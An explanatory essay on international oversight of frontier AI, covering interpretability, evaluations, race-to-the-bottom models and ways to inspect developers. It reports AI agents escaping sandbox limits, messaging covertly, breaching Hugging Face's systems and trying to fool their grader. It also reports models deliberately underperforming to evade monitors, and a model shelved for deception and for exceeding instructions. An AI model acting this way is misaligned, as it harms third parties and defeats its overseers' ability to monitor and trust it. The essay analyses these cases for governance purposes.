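# International oversight of AI risk and penalties for failing to understand AI systems

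## What is meant by international oversight of AI, and by understanding an AI system?

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that governments, or a body they create, monitor the development of powerful AI systems, agree on rules for it, and respond when a developer or state breaks them. Proposals for such oversight mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These systems write text and software, answer questions across many subjects, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

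Some people who build frontier AI now call for such oversight. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should scale up their systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He named outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies as possible enforcers. In the same month, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries coordinate first, followed by governments worldwide. An international body with the power to inspect and punish AI developers remains a proposal. One version would penalise a firm or a state for pressing ahead with a system it does not adequately understand, which raises the question of what it means to understand an AI system.

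### Why developers can build what they cannot explain

An ordinary computer program does what a programmer told it to. As Amodei points out in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, if a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, that is because somebody wrote that feature. When the feature malfunctions, an engineer can look for the faulty instruction.

A modern AI model is made differently, by a method called deep learning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes how it works. A model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Developers run very large amounts of text, images or other data through the network. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the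 weights to make the mistake smaller. For a language model, the task may simply be to predict the next word. After a huge number of repetitions, the network has billions or trillions of weights, none chosen by a person, that together produce fluent prose or working software. Later rounds of training refine the model's behaviour for particular uses.

Pachocki calls the result "grown more than designed", and Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener controls the water, light and trellis but not the exact shape of the branches. Training also aims at a target that only partly matches what the developer wants. Predicting the next word well is related to giving accurate, helpful answers but is a different goal.

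A developer can measure a model's performance without knowing how the model works, for example by scoring its answers against a key. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

### Three degrees of understanding

Suppose a bank uses a model to summarise companies' annual reports. The staff compare 500 summaries with the originals and find 490 accurate, so they now know something about what the system can do.

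Then the bank expands abroad and starts giving the model reports in Hungarian, reports from companies close to bankruptcy, and one report in which somebody has hidden a sentence telling any AI reader to praise the management. The 490 good summaries came from the old conditions, so they do not show whether the new summaries will be accurate. To know that in advance, the staff would have to be able to predict the model's behaviour in conditions they have not tested.

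Suppose an AI system leaves a large pension debt out of a summary. The footnote disclosing the debt may have been too long, the summaries in the training data may rarely have mentioned pensions, or the training may have rewarded cheerful summaries because readers rated them higher. Each cause requires a different fix and predicts different omissions in the future. Finding the actual cause means explaining why the system left out the debt. Asking the model is not enough, because its answer is another output and may not match the computation that produced the summary.

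Predicting what a system will do and explaining why it does it are separate abilities. Doctors predicted the effects of aspirin for decades before anyone could explain them, and an engineer who has explained one error may still be unable to forecast the next. In discussions of safety, understanding an AI system usually means having both abilities, and a good test score does not provide either.

Experiments show that a model's test scores can fail to predict its behavior. Bengio and colleagues describe language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. In other work, safeguards against harmful requests failed when a user put the request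 in the past tense.

A larger failure in 2026 involved OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading their work. Pachocki writes that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. Their training had carried over only partly to the new situation. Researchers call this carrying-over generalisation, and Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of it and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

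### Evaluation and interpretability

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, publishes an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. One of its coding tests gives the model a real software problem and grades the result on whether the software's maintainer would accept the change. For about 60 per cent of the index, the test makers keep the questions or answers private to reduce the chance that a model has already seen them in training. Safety evaluations are similar but test for dangerous skills, such as helping with a cyberattack.

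Evaluations are good evidence that a model can do something, but weaker evidence that it cannot or will not. Results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their true ability on tests.

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. For example, Anthropic's researchers traced what happens inside a model when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. As Amodei describes it, an internal pattern that stands for Dallas activates one that stands for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. This is a full explanation because it identifies the steps between question and answer. Researchers can also test such patterns by strengthening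 them. When Anthropic strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

The method is far from covering a whole model. Anthropic found more than 30 million such patterns in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. Bengio and colleagues caution that interpretability techniques depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them carelessly. Amodei was more hopeful in 2025, when Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

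### Compute and recursive self-improvement

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Analysts measure it in operations or in chips of a standard type. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor, by comparing how many operations each can perform at its peak. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. On this measure, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) puts the capacity of the world's AI chips at 17 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 50,000 in early 2022. Compute matters to oversight because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because it consists of physical equipment housed in buildings.

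Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, however, uses the term only for the end of that process, when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, and says that this has not happened. Amodei's September essay uses it for the process itself, which he says has begun across the industry. AI systems already do a large share of this work. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour.

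Anthropic found that its engineers' review of new code had become a bottleneck as Claude produced more of it. Amodei warns that the process, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

### Who builds frontier AI

A small number of companies, most of them American, build the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The research group Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Its figures are estimates, since developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and it knows the American industry better than the Chinese one.

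China is the only other country near the frontier of AI development. Its developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and several publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. In late October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, at 46, compared with 58 for the leading closed model. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

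The difference in hardware is wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. An oversight body would therefore have few developers to watch, but it could do little about frontier AI without the consent of the United States and China.

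### Four tasks for an international body

"International oversight" can refer to very different institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the functions such institutions could perform. The main ones for controlling risk are gathering evidence, setting standards, verifying compliance and imposing penalties. An organisation can do any of these without doing the rest.

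Gathering evidence includes monitoring, the continuing collection of information about AI development and its risks. The *International AI Safety Report* only collects such information and makes no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

Standards can likewise exist on their own. Ho and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found that the ISO, which publishes technical standards for industry, had already issued some for AI, but with little oversight or certification to support them.

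Verification means checking whether a party's declarations are true and whether it meets its obligations. Those obligations can be a company's own promises, so verification doesn't require an international standard. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their role is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. As he describes it, the role does not include punishing the company.

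A separate party can handle enforcement, which means imposing consequences on a party that has broken a rule. In aviation, Ho and colleagues note, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Governments can also disadvantage another country without an international body or a joint inspectorate. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, for example, restrict sales to China of certain AI chips or of the machines that make them, though these controls deny China an input and do not punish a breach of any shared safety rule.

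International oversight of AI is usually compared to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors verify states' declarations, and its board can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, which decides on sanctions.

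### The difficulty of inspecting knowledge

An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with a ledger. An AI inspector could similarly count chips in a data centre, though Anthropic warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". A rule against neglecting to understand an AI system concerns the quality of the developer's knowledge, which is spread across employees' memories, test results and internal documents. A developer can have many evaluations and still be wrong, in good faith, about how its model will behave next month.

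A rule also could not simply require developers to understand their systems, because none of them could comply. Builders in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Careful and careless developers would therefore both break a literal rule. A workable rule would have to distinguish ignorance that nobody could have remedied from competitive neglect, where a developer spends less on understanding a system than is safe because rivals who spend less get ahead. To find neglect, an inspector would have to judge what a careful developer would have found out in the same position, and how much knowledge is enough for a given system.

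In 2025, Amodei argued against making interpretability checks compulsory because it was not clear what a law should tell companies to do. He preferred that they disclose their safety practices. But disclosure leaves developers in control of the evidence. They keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that arose in training and their models' results on internal tests. They also have in-house models that are more capable than any the public can use. An inspector judging whether a company understands its most advanced system would depend on that company for access to the system and for most of the evidence about it.

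## Does competition lead developers to neglect understanding their systems?

Competition could lead developers to neglect understanding their systems, because studying a system takes time, staff and computing power that they could spend on building a more capable one. Researchers built formal models of this trade-off years before today's frontier systems existed, and the events of 2026 allow a partial test of them.

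### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

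A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, the teams usually differ so much in capability that a team gains very little by skimping on precautions. When µ is close to 0, skimping decides who wins, and every team drops its precautions altogether.

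Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, a disaster never happens, and each team's expected payoff is 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its AI avoids disaster nine times out of ten, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The careful team's expected payoff falls to about 0.41, which gives it a reason to cut its own precautions.

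Both teams stop cutting safety when they reach 0.5. A team that went down to 0.4 would again win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its AI would work in only 40 per cent of those cases, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. With both teams at 0.5, the winner causes a disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had kept complete safety.

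The same balancing gives a general formula. When a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk when the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. Gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. Having more teams or more enmity makes a disaster more likely.

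Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
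| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to keep its precautions low enough that the runner-up would not gain by taking even fewer. Its level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so it is less careful when its rival is close. Two teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 are on average a third apart, so at an enmity of 1 the winner's safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is two thirds. Teams that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals' cannot tell whether the race is close, so they settle on a middling level of care.

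Adding competitors does not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The result about information matters for an international monitor because publishing more about developers' progress could, by the logic of this model, intensify the race. Developers already know a good deal about each other's progress, since firms such as Artificial Analysis rank released systems. The model does not cover the effect of information about rivals' precautions, which might reassure a developer that it can be careful without losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capability makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires.

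These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, the race ends with the first AI, which determines the whole outcome, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. Every precaution reduces progress by an equal amount, although in practice an engineer who finds out why a system fails can often improve it. The least realistic assumption is that each team knows s, the chance that its own AI will work. Developers of frontier AI have no such number, and one criticism of them is that they do too little to find out.

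### Competition as a collective-action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, made a related argument about ordinary business competition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The race they describe can go on indefinitely, as companies try to stay ahead of each other. In their terms, a company cooperates if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety, security and the study of its systems' effects, and defects if it does not. Companies that cooperate still compete on everything else.

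Whether a developer neglects understanding its systems depends on the payoffs and on how much it trusts its rival to cooperate. Suppose that cooperating means working to understand one's systems and defecting means neglecting to. A company gets 3 if both it and its rival cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 if it defects alone and 0 if it cooperates alone. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both companies end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that customers start to avoid careless developers, so that defecting alone brings only 2. If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whenever p is above one half.

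Changes in either payoffs or trust can therefore restore cooperation. Askell and colleagues point out that the two also reinforce each other. A company that gives credible evidence that it is being careful gives its rivals a reason to be careful too, and distrust spreads in the same way.

Many industries reward speed without a collapse in safety. Drug companies, for example, gain a great deal from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think these companies don't race to the bottom probably because regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize them for unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex system is, and regulators often lack the detailed understanding of the technology that they need. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the system, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company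 could pay.

In this account, poor understanding also causes underinvestment. A company that cannot measure its system's risks may be overconfident about them and spend too little on reducing them. Askell and colleagues note that such a company defects without intending to. An outsider would struggle to distinguish this company from one that knowingly took the risk.

Their argument depends on an advantage to being first, and they concede that there may not be one. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and some research on business finds that latecomers often do better. In AI, Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, so a lead is often short-lived and may be worth less than it seems. But a short gap also means a close race, which is when both accounts predict the most skimping.

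Repeated competition encourages care because companies can reward each other's restraint and retaliate against carelessness. Askell and colleagues therefore say that an analysis of a single round is likely to be too pessimistic. They add that very rapid progress would make competition more like a single round. If recursive self-improvement let one developer pull far ahead within months, its rivals might have no later chance to respond.

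### What AI company employees say about the pressure

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later.

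According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signers gave "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. Some of that pressure is financial, since about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Some comes from competition with China, because American companies and officials fear that Chinese developers will overtake them if they slow down alone.

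Support was uneven across the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

These people are well placed to know what pressure they work under, and employees of rival companies rarely agree in public that competition constrains them. But their statement is about the pace of development, and a company can develop quickly and still study its systems thoroughly if it can pay for both. The signers did not report that their employers had cut particular tests or research teams. Some of them also had an interest in the outcome. Rules that slow everyone down can benefit the companies already in front, and Amodei acknowledges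 that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning shaping regulation for its own benefit.

Their claim that no company can act alone also needs qualifying. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped word the statement, and he had also spoken to White House officials about a need to slow down. But by September he was saying that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

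### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The clearest recent case of a developer failing to understand its own systems came to light a week before the statement. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several systems on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must find and use weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the trouble came from an internal research model that the company never planned to release.

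OpenAI invited two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine what the agents had done. They spent a total of six days at the company, and their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

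The investigators read the agents' written reasoning. Within four hours, the agents had discovered how to cheat on the whole test, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained this way. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

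OpenAI had not predicted this behaviour and could explain it only after weeks of investigation. Some of the evidence had been available earlier. When its researchers reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the model, they found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and communicated without permission as the run went on. In late May, a team at the company had noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what those observations meant. They rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed.

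OpenAI also had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. It used this on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may overstate what its July tools could have done, because its researchers had since used their knowledge of the incident to improve their monitoring methods. Even so, OpenAI could have learned much of what it missed by using its existing tools more widely and passing warnings on.

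It is unclear whether competition caused these lapses. In its account, OpenAI blames flaws in training, gaps in its safeguards and poor handling of early warnings, and does not mention rivals. The outside investigators could not settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately run the tests with fewer protections to see what its models could do. A company without competitors could have done the same, and could also have failed to pass a warning from one team to another.

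One finding closely fits the account of Askell and colleagues. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The internal tests ran without these protections, which customers had. Companies have a commercial reason to control what their customers use, but that reason is weaker for a research model that no customer will see. In this case, the victim was an outside company.

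### Delayed and cancelled releases

OpenAI's response to the incident is evidence that a developer can stop even in a close race. The company paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. It reported significant costs and delays to its research. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described a partial pause in work on OpenAI's next model as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities.

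The delay was short, and OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Nolan had reported in July that OpenAI's policy was to pause development at the critical level until it could build better controls. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections before the release, and it limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The release is therefore compatible with the policy if the new controls were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself.

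eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that, by OpenAI's assessment, Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of monitoring evasion, Astra sometimes escaped detection by deliberately performing below its ability. A company might well release such a model because of competitive pressure, or because it believed its other protections made up for the reduced monitoring.

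OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

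OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI was launching products rapidly and had close rivals, so in a strict race to the bottom it would have released the model anyway. ABC News reported that the company had also put off going public that year while it continued its safety work, although both it and Anthropic were heading for potentially record-breaking offerings.

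Some circumstances made the decision easier. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than four weeks earlier, so OpenAI already had a strong product to sell, and by mid-November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second in Artificial Analysis' ranking. The Hugging Face incident was recent, and another public failure would have hurt the company. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product for most customers, so safety and commercial interest partly aligned.

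The cancellation also involved faults that OpenAI's tests had found. According to the theory, competitive neglect would mostly consist of work that a company never did, such as a test nobody ran or an odd result nobody had time to explain. A developer can respond responsibly to every bad result it gets and still test too little.

### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can push developers to take more care. He makes the argument most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November. If one successful company shows that a responsible practice is workable, others face pressure to adopt it. Rivals can copy published safety techniques, and detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders judge the whole industry.

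His most concrete example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the press. In terms of the payoffs above, skilled recruits and cautious customers raise the reward for careful behaviour and make carelessness less profitable.

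A recent example supports him. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and within days ABC News reported that Altman had called the step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. No law required either company to do so. Promises are easy to make, however, and the example will be stronger evidence if OpenAI's evaluators get the access that Anthropic described.

The rest of the evidence for a race to the top comes mainly from Amodei, whose company was founded on the idea. He writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices would show that a company can resist the pressure and survive, but not that its rivals became more careful as a result.

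Competition for reputation works best for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can find out whether a company publishes risk reports or admits outside evaluators, but can hardly tell whether its researchers understand why their newest model behaves as it does. A customer has even less information. Competition for reputation might therefore lead companies to publish more reports and make more visible commitments without understanding their systems much better.

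Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and does not claim that the race to the top is enough. He admits a tension in his own strategy, because a company that leads has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. In September he wrote that investing in preventing risks was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow down so that prevention could keep up. In November he called for legislation.

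### How far neglect is shown

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that OpenAI, over a few months, did too little to understand its systems. It did not make full use of the warnings and tools it had, as it has admitted. The evidence that competition causes such neglect is indirect. It consists of theoretical models in which competition leads developers to skimp, and insiders' testimony that competition stops them from slowing down. The two agree, but neither links a particular omission to a particular rival.

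Spending figures would be a better test, but companies tend to describe their spending in words rather than numbers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about the risks of AI. OpenAI said after the incident that it was investing "significantly more" computing power in monitoring its models' reasoning. Neither statement includes a percentage or an earlier figure for comparison.

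A percentage alone could also mislead. "Safety" can include filters that block harmful requests, protection against hackers, and research into why a model behaves as it does. Only the last is directly about understanding. A company could double its safety budget and spend all the new money on filters. It could also double its interpretability research and still understand its newest model less well than the previous one, if the models grew more complex faster than the research advanced.

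Even if a company spent less on understanding its systems, competition might not be the cause. The company might have moved the money to an earlier launch to beat a rival, or its researchers might have found cheaper methods. To separate these causes, an investigator could compare how long the company tested its models when a competitor was about to release one and when none was. A record of a meeting in which managers dropped a test to meet a launch date, and gave a rival's plans as the reason, would be more direct evidence. A company would have little reason to publish such a record, so an investigator would need access to its internal documents and to the people who took part.

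## How could an inspector tell whether a developer understands its system?

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so even an inspector with full access to a developer's documents and staff would have to decide what to measure instead. Proposals rely on things that are easier to check. Input measures count the money, staff or computing power that a developer devotes to safety. Process measures check whether it follows set procedures, such as publishing risk reports and admitting outside evaluators. Outcome measures test whether it can demonstrate understanding, for example by finding a flaw that somebody has planted in a model. A developer with poor understanding might pass any of these checks, but inputs are the easiest to misrepresent.

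### Counting money, staff and compute

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. This would include work on interpretability, making AI systems honest and robust, and testing them for dangerous abilities. The figure was proposed as a spending target, but a government could make it a rule and send auditors to check a company's accounts.

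Suppose a company spends $9 billion a year on AI research, including $500 million on interpretability and safety evaluations. To comply, it must spend one third of the total, $3 billion, on safety. It already spends $1 billion on protecting its models from hackers and $1.5 billion on the later rounds of training that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both could reasonably be called safety work. If the company reclassifies them as safety spending, it reaches exactly one third without doing any new research.

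A narrower definition would stop this tactic, but much of the work serves both safety and the product, so companies could still argue over what counts. Staff numbers have the same weakness, because a company can change job titles.

Compute is harder to relabel because logs can show which chips ran which job, but an outsider needs access to those logs to check. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to that share.

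Input figures are still useful for identifying the worst cases. A developer that spends almost nothing on studying its models is almost certainly neglecting them, and an auditor can check that spending without any knowledge of AI.

### Risk reports and safety cases

A process rule specifies the steps a developer must take, but not what it must find. Anthropic (2026) proposed one to lawmakers in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the others worse. Each report would describe what the models can do, how they could cause harm, what safeguards the company has and what risk remains. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the most capable models, question the company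 and publish a review.

Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to produce a more demanding document called a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its author breaks one overall claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

OpenAI has begun to write safety cases for its training runs. It recently asked Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI models, to assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four smaller claims that Apollo will examine: training did not reward subversion, demanding tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A critic can challenge each claim separately. The claim about demanding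 tests, for instance, depends on the quality of the tests.

A developer can produce a complete safety case without understanding its system. Engineers had recently finished a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet when one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

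Expert reviewers can catch weak reasoning that a checklist would miss. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May, it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. An inspector who checked only that the report existed, or only that its conclusion was right, would have passed it.

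In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found a different kind of problem in the next report. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer that misjudges whether its models have crossed such a threshold can react too late even if it follows every required step.

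In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that outsiders can verify much at this stage. She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's aims match its developer's), but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests.

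Cotra wants outside investigators to generate new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists elsewhere could judge both the investigators and the developers. If the evidence isn't published, readers have to trust the investigators' judgement, which makes it easier for a company to choose lenient investigators.

### Evaluators inside the company

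Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research (2026) argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that such tests come too late to catch failures like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends partly on procedures that an outsider cannot test, such as how staff respond to an alarming result.

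Evaluators embedded in a company could help an inspector judge whether it understands its system. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he wanted them to help assess the company's training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

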